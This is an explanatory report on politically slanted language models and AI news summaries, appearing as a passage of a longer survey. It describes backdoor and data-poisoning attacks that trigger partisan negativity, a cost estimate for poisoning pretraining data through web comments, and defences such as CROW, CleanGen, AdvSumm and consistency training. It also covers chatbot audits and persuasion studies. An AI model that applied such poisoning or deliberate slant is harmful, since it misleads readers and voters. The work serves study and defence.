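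The high score of preference training for Biden is also misleading. Three of the four models that produced it scored between 0.19 and 0.23 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Random guessing would score 0.25, and the clean model scored 0.46. A customer would notice that something was wrong with these three models. The models poisoned by Virtual Prompt Injection still scored 0.46.

### Why praise was harder to instil

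None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best result was a negativity score of 0.10, compared with the clean model's 0.13. Yan and colleagues had already suggested that a model that starts out positive has little room to become more so. In their tests, 82.5% of clean Alpaca's answers about Biden were positive, and poisoning raised this to 93%.

Das and colleagues add that positive answers are harder for the model to learn. They measured how predictable the training answers were to the clean model, using perplexity:

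perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Topic | Positive answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 |

The negative answers were more predictable on every topic. Das and colleagues argue that a small training set can't easily overcome this advantage. They did not test this directly, for example by rewording the positive answers until both kinds were equally predictable.

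Their scale may explain much of the asymmetry. It runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a neutral answer and a very positive one can both score close to 0. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately and found that poisoning raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73%. This 37.5-point rise was larger than the 22-point rise in negative answers when they poisoned the model in the other direction. Praise may be fairly easy to instil when the model starts out neutral.

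### What CROW and CleanGen cost

Das and colleagues tried two defences that don't require knowing the trigger. One of them, CROW, retrains the suspect model to keep its internal activity changing smoothly from layer to layer, because this activity tends to change smoothly for normal inputs and more erratically when a backdoor is active.

CleanGen checks a model's output as it is generated, without changing the model. It compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each token with the probability that a second, trusted model assigns to it. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the trusted model.

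The table gives average results for the models trained to be negative:

| Method | Negativity: no defence | CROW | CleanGen | MMLU: no defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
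| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The CROW defense had no effect on the slant from Virtual Prompt Injection, the most effective attack, but still lowered the model's knowledge score. It removed the slant introduced by ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered the knowledge score by about a quarter. It overcorrected some models trained to praise, leaving them more negative than the clean model.

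CleanGen brought every attack close to the clean model's 0.13 without harming the knowledge scores. But it has to keep two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead. The test conditions also favored CleanGen, because the trusted model was Llama 2 as it was before the attack. A customer who had that model could use it directly and wouldn't need CleanGen. With a different trusted model, CleanGen might replace harmless wording or miss a slant that both models share.

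### Larger models and harmless-looking data

Attackers can also target preference data, which teach a model which of two answers people prefer. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) poisoned 3% of such data to make models mention Trump or immigration whenever a request ended with a certain short question. It tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. Mentions of Trump rose by 96 percentage points in Llama 2 7B but by only 2 in Llama 2 13B. In Qwen 2.5, they rose by 2 points in the 7B model and 84 in the 14B model. The test counted answers that criticised Trump the same as answers that praised him, so it doesn't measure political slant.

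The most relevant result for larger models is from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), which trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check. On unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the model trained on right-leaning answers then moved right by an average of 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left by 0.17. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original model's.

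Training on just 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three quarters of this effect. A company that trains a model on such material could therefore give it a political slant by accident, and an attacker could claim to have done so. A filter for inaccurate answers would probably miss the data, because the answers are factually defensible.

Graham and colleagues' training shifted the slant of their models' output across many subjects, while Yan and colleagues' attack affected only its target topic. This is probably because Graham and colleagues trained only on slanted examples. When they mixed in an equal amount of general data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained one still leaned clearly right in only two of ten subject areas. The effect was also smaller in another model, Gemma 3 12B, and on a separate test based on opinion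 surveys.

Slanted text may also enter a model earlier, during training on huge collections of web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites work by Waight and colleagues, who found media coordinated by the Chinese state in such collections. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

An outsider might try to add text of his own through website comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate the chance that a comment-based attempt on a random web page ends up in training data:

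3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% survive text extraction × 5.5% pass the filters = 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. But Graf and colleagues measured preferences between companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The larger of these models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. It is unclear how much of a political slant would survive in a full-sized chat model.

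### From chat answers to summaries

When a model answers a question such as "What do you think of Biden's health care plan?", it can choose its own facts, critics and conclusion, but when it summarizes an article, the article supplies them. If the report on the Marlow budget quotes only one critic of Mayor Ruiz, Hale, a reader could catch a poisoned model adding others by checking the source. The model could still leave out the libraries or end with Hale's criticism. Poisoning may therefore affect summaries less than chat answers, but the effect could also be harder to see.

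The backdoor might also fail to activate. In the chat tests, the request was about the topic, whereas a request for a summary may mention no topic, and the politician's name may appear only once in the middle of a long article. Another test by Yan and colleagues suggests that a change of task can weaken a backdoor. They trained Alpaca to insert a harmless line of code when writing programs, then asked it to complete unfinished ones. It inserted the line in 39.6% of cases, while the teacher did so in 95.7% when explicitly told to. They give the change of task as one possible reason.

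*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* comes closest to filling the gap. It poisoned the summarization examples used to train several chat models, including Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. The poisoned summaries reversed the article's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced demographic stereotypes, but none favored a political side. Its data filter selects the examples with the most influence on the model and then checks them for those four faults. A calm, accurate summary that left out one party's case could pass all four checks.

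A direct test would train three versions of a current chat model: one on clean data, one with slanted answers to questions about a politician, and one with slanted summaries of articles about the same politician. All three would then summarize the same articles, some mentioning the politician in the headline, some only in passing, and some not at all. Without knowing which model wrote each summary, readers from both parties would compare it with the article and judge which side the summary helped.

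The effect of the poison would be

effect = (poisoned − clean, on articles with the name) − (poisoned − clean, on other articles)

Suppose readers rate summaries from −2 (helps the Democrats a lot) to +2 (helps the Republicans a lot). On articles about Ruiz, the poisoned model averages 0.5 and the clean one 0.1, a difference of 0.4. On other articles, they average 0.2 and 0.1, a difference of 0.1. The effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points towards the Republicans. Subtracting the difference on other articles separates a targeted slant from a general shift like the one Graham and colleagues found. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times and try to slant the model towards the other party, since a single run might lean one way by chance.

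An operator could concentrate on checking the summarizing examples in the training data if only the slanted summaries had an effect, but would have to check the rest of the data as well if the slanted answers also affected the model's summaries.

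## Partisan sources in AI news answers, and the effect of slanted summaries on readers

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, partisans can get their material into AI answers by publishing it where chatbots search for news. A 2026 audit found that when popular chatbots answered questions about the US midterm elections, they often cited partisan websites posing as local newspapers and almost never mentioned that the sites were partisan. How much of the sites' slant ended up in the answers is less clear. Experiments suggest that slant in the answers would matter, because people who read a one-sided summary moved slightly towards its side, at least for the next few minutes.

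### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Journalists call such websites "pink slime", after a cheap filler made from beef scraps. Columbia Journalism Review links the name to the sites' heavy use of low-cost, automated stories. One network, Metric Media, has more than 1,200 sites and presents itself as a remedy for the decline of local news.

By late October 2022, shortly before the midterms, these publishers had spent an estimated $3.94 million on Facebook and Instagram ads that year (Fortune, 2022). When a chatbot draws on one of their sites, the publisher reaches a reader without buying an ad.

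Groups on both the left and the right are behind partisan news sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), drawing on reporting by a local outlet, the Juneau Independent, describes two publications aimed at Alaska's Senate race. The left-leaning American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers could hardly guess either connection from the names. The Juneau Independent had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent.

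### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites, published an audit in Politico Magazine. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. The analysts picked 12 pink slime sites, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited pink slime sites, and only one noted that a site was partisan. In the text of 7.7% of the answers, the chatbots cited only pink slime sites, although a list at the end included other sources.

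The percentages fit 24 questions per chatbot, which gives these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a pink slime site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

A single answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large to be due to chance, but Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer.

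Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts say the left-leaning sites' more frequent posting may explain more of this gap than any bias in the chatbots. An auditor could check this by counting the relevant articles available from each side. If the left-leaning sites had published three times as many, a chatbot that picked articles at random would also cite them about three times as often. Only a larger ratio would suggest bias in the chatbot.

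The audit took its questions from the pink slime sites' own coverage, so pink slime articles on the subject existed every time. Its 48.2% citation rate therefore does not apply to election answers in general. If such subjects made up 5% of voters' questions, and chatbots never cited the sites otherwise, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 48.2%, or 2.4%. Nobody knows the real share of such questions, but it is probably higher for local races, where few other outlets cover the candidates.

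Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models with web search checked claims. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources they cited "generally credible", and the fact-checking site PolitiFact was the most common. The mix of sources still skewed left, so a chatbot can avoid disreputable sites and yet rely more on one side.

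NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem. In May, it announced that its browser extension would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026). The extension costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how the analysts chose the sites and questions. It matters less for the counts, because whether an answer cites a given site is a matter of fact.

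Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by repeating the audit, though. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that a repeat weeks or months later will probably produce different answers. New reporting appears in the meantime, and answers also depend on the user's location, language and subscription.

### Citing a site without taking its side

Suppose a Democratic group runs a website called the Marlow Courier. A chatbot answering a question about the city budget could cite the Courier for a fact, such as the 5–4 vote. It could repeat the Courier's claim that Democrats "saved" two libraries. Or it could write that the Courier, run by a Democratic group, praises the budget. All three would count as citations in NewsGuard's main figure, but only the second adopts the site's slant.

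The analysts believe that chatbots adopt the slant of partisan sources. Their opening paragraphs, reprinted in SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), say that voters are receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The citation counts are only indirect evidence. The best hint is that 13 of 168 answers (7.7%) named only partisan sources in their text.

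An auditor could measure the effect by asking each question with the site available to the chatbot and again with it blocked, then comparing the slant of the answers. Each condition would need several runs because answers also vary by chance, as they did in the FlippedRAG experiments.

Links also don't always show where a claim came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research on AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Most of these unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were made up.

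Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test that rated the answers themselves. Almost a quarter of the responses failed its check for neutrality. For each chatbot, Forum AI gives the ratio of failures that leaned left to failures that leaned right, or the reverse. The next table puts these ratios beside NewsGuard's results:

| Chatbot | Direction of its neutrality failures | Answers citing pink slime |
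|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 left for every 1 right | 70.8% |
| Claude | 13 left for every 1 right | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 5 left for every 1 right | 41.7% |
| Grok | 4 right for every 1 left | 29.2% |

The four chatbots come in the same order in both columns, and about three quarters of the pink slime citations were to left-leaning sites. Using more of this material might make a chatbot lean further left, but a chatbot that leans left for other reasons might also cite more left-leaning sources. The matching order could also be a coincidence, since four items fall into the same order by chance once in 24 times. The two tests also used different questions.

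The ratios do not measure how slanted each chatbot is overall. A chatbot with 16 left-leaning failures and 1 right-leaning failure in 1,000 answers would be more neutral than one with 200 of each.

Some of the slant in Forum AI's test came from factual errors that a fact-checker could catch. When asked to compare childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, such as overstating American costs or understating foreign ones.

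The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines very different faults, so it is a poor measure of slant.

The chatbots also cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy. Citing such outlets can be a fault, but an answer about China's position on Taiwan might reasonably cite the Global Times if it identifies the newspaper as state-controlled.

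### Websites written for chatbots

Some people now publish material for chatbots to read. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had only basic information about him and did not mention his focus on helping small businesses. After he published a set of questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots connected his personal history to his policy goals. He found this easier than expected and kept working on it.

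Lloyd deliberately changed the chatbots' answers in his own favour, but it would be harsh to call this manipulation, because he used open campaign material on a site that carried his name. If a chatbot presented his description of himself as its own judgment, voters would still get a one-sided summary, but the fault would lie mostly with the chatbot.

Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report that chatbots frequently used three small sites for voting information, and that all three depended almost entirely on AI to gather and summarize it. One of them, The Ballot Brief, was founded by Ben Torres Ezrick, who used AI agents to compile information on thousands of candidates and hoped to attract chatbots as well as people. In The Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election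 and Copilot in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed more than 680,000 references by Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

Ezrick's stated aim was to help voters, and nothing in the report suggests that he favoured a party. Even so, if his agents made more mistakes about one party's candidates, chatbots might repeat those mistakes hundreds of thousands of times. A partisan who built or bought a site with this reach would also find it much easier to influence AI answers than the attackers in the laboratory studies, who had to work out how a retriever ranks documents.

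Pink slime publishers have a political aim, but the citation counts don't show that they were trying to reach chatbots. They may have been writing only for voters, as they were in 2022. To prove an attempt to manipulate chatbots, an auditor would need other evidence, such as pages that human visitors never see or instructions from a publisher to its staff.

### Chatbots and foreign falsehoods

NPR and NewsGuard tested whether chatbots repeat false stories, which comes closer to measuring adoption than counting citations does. In mid-July 2026 they used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, with two questions for each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

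An answer counted as a debunk if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was muddled. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

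On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still more than half the time. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for under half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often. However, NPR held the AI tools to a stricter standard. An AI answer had to challenge the false story to pass, while a page of search results needed only one relevant link that did not uncritically repeat it, even if that link just gave background and few people would click on it. This difference makes the chatbots' result more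 impressive and may partly explain the summaries' higher failure rate.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the failure rates do not describe everyday searches.

The test also shows that a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing its claims. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, yet most of the chatbots' answers rejected the false stories. Claude's answers cited these sites more often when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, or stories with few reliable reports may have been harder to check. Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are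 scarce.

Even a correct warning can come too late in an answer to help. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The answer first mentioned the lack of official confirmation in its sixth paragraph, then repeated it at the end.

In a more recent case with a worse outcome, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

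Timing may explain some of the difference. Several of the stories in NPR's test had been around for months, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all of them. NewsGuard says models start to cite corrections once they are published. A false story that appears during early voting can reach a chatbot before any correction exists.

The chatbots' good results in NPR's test are weak evidence that they would resist domestic slant. A chatbot can look up whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, but a pink slime article can be selective without containing any false claims to correct.

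### How one-sided search summaries affected 2,004 people

The best evidence on how summaries affect readers comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They recruited 2,004 US adults who matched the population in age, sex and party affiliation. Each person saw a mock search results page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

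Every page showed the same 12 results for its topic, in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summary from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

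This design suits the study of slanted summaries well because the summaries added no facts, so any effect had to come from selection, emphasis and presentation. People with a summary spent no longer on the page than people without one.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far their average answers differed from those of the group without a summary:

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
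|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy view | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The policy questions asked about support for restrictions. Xu and colleagues presumably reversed the scores so that a minus sign means more support for restrictions, since they report that opinions moved towards the summary's side.

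They also express each difference as Cohen's d, which divides it by the typical spread of people's answers:

d = difference between group averages / standard deviation

The effect on attitudes was d = 0.25 for the summary of benefits and d = 0.27 for the summary of harms. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the summary of benefits would be more favourable than a random person who saw no summary about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. This is a small effect, but it came from one short text on a page that also showed the opposing arguments.

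Attitudes shifted more when the summary stood at the top. For summaries of harms, the top position added 0.26 points to the shift. For summaries of benefits it added 0.15, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. Assuming that the figures in the table are averages of the two positions, the shifts were roughly:

| Summary | At the top | In the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +0.45 | +0.30 |
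| Harms | −0.53 | −0.27 |

Moving a summary down the page would weaken but not eliminate its effect on attitudes. Its position made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic. For summaries of harms, familiarity made no significant difference to attitudes. If the first pattern holds in politics, a slanted summary would influence readers most when it covers something unfamiliar, such as an obscure candidate or a local budget. Yan and colleagues found models easier to poison on the topic of OpenAI than on abortion, and suspected that familiarity had a similar effect on models.

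The experiment has limits. Participants could not click on the results or choose what to search for, and the web addresses were fictitious, so they could not judge the sources. None of the topics was a contest between parties, where many people already have firm loyalties. The experiment also lacked a balanced AI summary for comparison. The opposite effects of the two versions show that their slant mattered, but a balanced summary might also have changed opinions, for example by making the topic seem simpler.

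### When a model argues for one side

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Their opinions moved towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, which the researchers describe as at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising.

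That average includes some models explicitly instructed to argue for one side, and these shifted opinions by more than 10 points compared with the rest. The researchers detected no effect from models without such instructions, and their margin of error ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

This supports distinguishing deliberate slant from models' default slant. Xu and colleagues' summaries were also deliberately one-sided. Neither study shows that the milder slant found in some browser summaries would influence readers. An operator who adds a partisan prompt to a digest should expect more influence than one who picks a model with a slight lean, although readers can't raise objections and get a reply as they can in a conversation.

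The lack of an average effect might also hide effects on particular issues. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that models that looked moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions on specific topics, some to the left and some to the right. A reader who uses a digest mainly for one topic could therefore see a consistent slant even if the model looks moderate on average.

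People who followed the news closely or took an interest in politics were no more resistant than others. Party loyalty seemed to offer some resistance, because people's views shifted less when the model argued against their own party. A slanted digest might therefore have more effect on people who already agree with its side, or who have no party, than on its opponents. Strengthening supporters' views can still matter politically, although it is different from changing their votes.

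### How long the effect might last

Xu and colleagues asked participants for their opinions immediately after they viewed the page, and half finished the whole study within four minutes and 34 seconds. The results therefore show an immediate reaction, which may have faded within hours. Aldahoul and colleagues note that earlier research on political persuasion mostly found small effects that decayed quickly.

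A digest differs from a single advertisement because people may read it every day. A simple model shows why the rate of fading matters. Suppose each slanted summary moves a reader by s points and a share r of the total shift survives until the next day. After many days, the shift just after reading levels off at

total shift = s / (1 − r)

If each daily summary shifts a reader's opinion by 0.1 points and half of the shift survives each day, the total levels off at 0.2 points. If 90% survives, it levels off at 1 point. In practice, each repeated summary would probably have less effect, and readers would also hear the other side elsewhere. An experiment could test this by giving people a slanted or neutral digest for several weeks and asking for their opinions a month after the digests stopped.

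The size of the audience limits the effect on the public. Novaknown cites a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 13% of US adults said they used chatbots to get news. If a summary moved each of them by 0.4 points on a six-point scale, the average opinion of all adults would move by about 0.05 points (0.13 × 0.4), which would hardly show in a national poll. Such a shift could matter more in a close local race, and summaries above search results also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot.

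### Whether readers notice, and whom they trust

A reader who recognises slant can discount it, but the signs are often missing. Only one of the 81 answers that cited pink slime sites in NewsGuard's audit mentioned that the site was partisan, and names like The Alaska Independent do not reveal this. In the study of DiscourseFlip's planted documents, people who were looking for manipulation often suspected it but usually named the wrong target.

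In Xu and colleagues' study, participants' opinions moved towards a slanted summary even though four results on the same page contradicted it. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied on the summary to save effort. The study did not ask whether the summary seemed one-sided, so some participants may also have noticed the slant and accepted the arguments anyway.

People who read the summary rated how much they trusted it and how useful it was. Trust was about the same for summaries of benefits and summaries of harms, but people found the summaries of harms more useful. An attacker might therefore do better by warning about an opponent's policy than by praising his own side's. A digest that chose summaries by user ratings could also drift unintentionally towards alarming ones. Because both versions were one-sided, the ratings do not show whether people would trust a balanced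 summary more.

Among participants with more general trust in AI, summaries of benefits had more influence on attitudes and intentions, and summaries of harms had more influence on intentions and policy views. A digest with a good reputation may therefore be a more valuable target than an obscure one, because its readers have less reason to check what it leaves out. This evidence is only suggestive, since participants rated their trust in AI after seeing the page, and the summary could have affected their ratings.

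## Protecting a news digest

The operator of a news digest often can't tell whether or how someone is attacking it, because a partisan prompt, a planted document and a poisoned model can all lead to the same slanted summary. The most widely useful defence is therefore to check the summaries, which doesn't require knowing the cause. Two training methods, AdvSumm and consistency training, also reduce the slant that models add by default, but their developers did not test them against deliberate manipulation of summaries.

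### Training on worst-case changes

In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) treat bias as a kind of fragility. A summarizer learns accidental associations during training, and a small change in the article, such as a different name, can trigger them. *AdvSumm* therefore trains the summarizer on deliberately difficult versions of each article.

Their method suits summarizers with two parts: an encoder, which turns the article into lists of numbers (its embedding), and a decoder, which writes the summary from those numbers. An added component, the Perturber, changes the embedding before the decoder uses it:

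e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

Here e is the embedding and L is the error, meaning how far the model's output is from the reference summary. The sign is +1 where raising a number would increase the error and −1 where lowering it would. Suppose two of the embedding's numbers are 0.50 and −0.20, the slopes of the error at them are 0.03 and −0.40, and ε is 0.01. The numbers become 0.51 and −0.21. Both move by 0.01, although the second affects the error far more. The result is roughly the most harmful change of that size. The encoder and decoder then learn to produce the original reference summary from the altered numbers.

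For the political test, Gupta and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' sets of AllSides reports with neutral summaries, 2,453 for training and 307 for testing. They also used Lee and colleagues' score for emotional words, where lower is better:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Emotional-word score |
|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary training | 45.9 | 2.09 |
| BART, with paraphrased articles added | 46.5 | 2.17 |
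| BART, AdvSumm | 43.0 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary training | 44.8 | 3.26 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 41.1 | 0.84 |

AdvSumm cut the score by more than half in both models but also lowered ROUGE by about three or four points. Adding paraphrases of the training articles did not help.

The score is a weak measure of slant, though. When the researchers raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1, Flan-T5's score fell further, to 0.45, but its ROUGE-1 dropped sharply to 14.5. The summaries rated "least biased" overlapped least with the references. Because the score is a sum, summaries that contain less tend to score lower, which may explain some of the improvement at 0.01. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores context. One AdvSumm summary of a church shooting also contained a fabricated claim that three people were wounded.

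The AdvSumm study also tested whether a person's name led a model to invent a nationality for them. AdvSumm reduced such errors from 5.6% to 1.8% in BART but hardly changed Flan-T5's rate, which was already below 1%. This test is the closest the study comes to an attack triggered by a name, but the models learned to associate names with nationalities during ordinary training.

The Perturber is designed to make the summary worse, not to shift its political slant. AdvSumm might still help against small edits such as look-alike letters, since these also disturb the embedding. It would probably not help against poisoned training summaries. The method trains the model to reproduce the reference summary despite perturbations, so if an attacker had slanted the references, the model might learn the slant more firmly. Gupta and colleagues left adapting the method to decoder-only models, the design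 behind most chatbots, for future work.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A slanted answer can look reasonable until readers compare it with the same model's answer to the opposite request. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a short list of narrower criticisms instead. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, built a benchmark of mirrored requests like these.

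The test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model is asked to describe or argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. Each of these four requests is worded in five ways, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests. An LLM judge compares the two answers in each pair, looking for 38 techniques such as omitting context, choosing loaded words or demanding more proof from one side. The result is the model's sentiment consistency.

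Another judge rates how directly each answer helps. Phan and colleagues call the average rating "consistency", though it does not compare the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about 50%, the same as one that half helped both. The benchmark needs both measures because a model could appear balanced by hedging on everything, or helpful by writing propaganda for whoever asked.

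The training does not compare pairs directly either. For about 500 neutral requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one subtly left-leaning answer and one subtly right-leaning one. A judge then placed the trained model's own answer on a five-point scale between them. The reward is

reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

The reward is the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score. An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, one a step away gets 2, and one at either end gets 1. A helpful answer gets 3 points for helpfulness, an evasive one gets 1, and a broken one gets 0. A balanced, helpful answer therefore gets a reward of 12, a slightly slanted but helpful one gets 6, and a balanced but evasive one gets only 4. For another 500 requests, which ask how good or bad something is, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

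The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the final test:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |

The trained model also came first under three other judges. On a separate public test of whether models help both sides equally, its score rose from 82% to 98%. These are large improvements, but the judges used the same list of techniques in training and in the main test, and no people rated the answers, so the model may partly have learned what such judges reward.

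Phan and colleagues did not test summaries or attacks. Their training could even make a partisan prompt more effective, because half of it rewards the model for giving one-sided help on request. An operator who asked for Republican or Democratic summaries might get better ones.

Mirrored tests could still be useful for a digest. An auditor could rewrite the Marlow story so that five Republicans pass the same budget over the objections of four Democrats, then compare the two summaries. If the Democrats "adopt" the budget in one summary and the Republicans "force it through" in the other, the digest is treating the parties differently. Like Zhou and Tan's name swaps, this test would separate the summarizer's slant from the article's.

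### How many summaries to check

An auditor who can see only the articles and summaries has to decide how much slant is suspicious. The illustrative calculation below assumes that 2.6% of neutral articles normally get summaries that lean towards one particular side, about the average rate per side in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. The auditor counts only those summaries.

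In a random sample of 100 neutral articles, the chance of seven or more slanted summaries is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.026^k × 0.974^(100 − k), for k from 0 to 6

This comes to about 2%, so the auditor could reasonably investigate whenever the count reaches seven.

Now suppose an attacker has trained the summarizer to slant every story about one politician, who appears in 1% of the articles. The overall rate rises only to

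0.99 × 2.6% + 0.01 × 100% = 3.6%

| Situation | Overall rate | Chance of seven or more in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.6% | 2% |
| General slant | 10% | 88% |
| Every story about one name | 3.6% | 7% |

The audit would usually detect a partisan prompt that affected the whole digest, but it would miss the attack on one politician's name 93% of the time. More than a third of the audit's samples would contain no stories about that politician. The auditor would need about 2,500 articles for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and even then could not tell from the total which politician was targeted.

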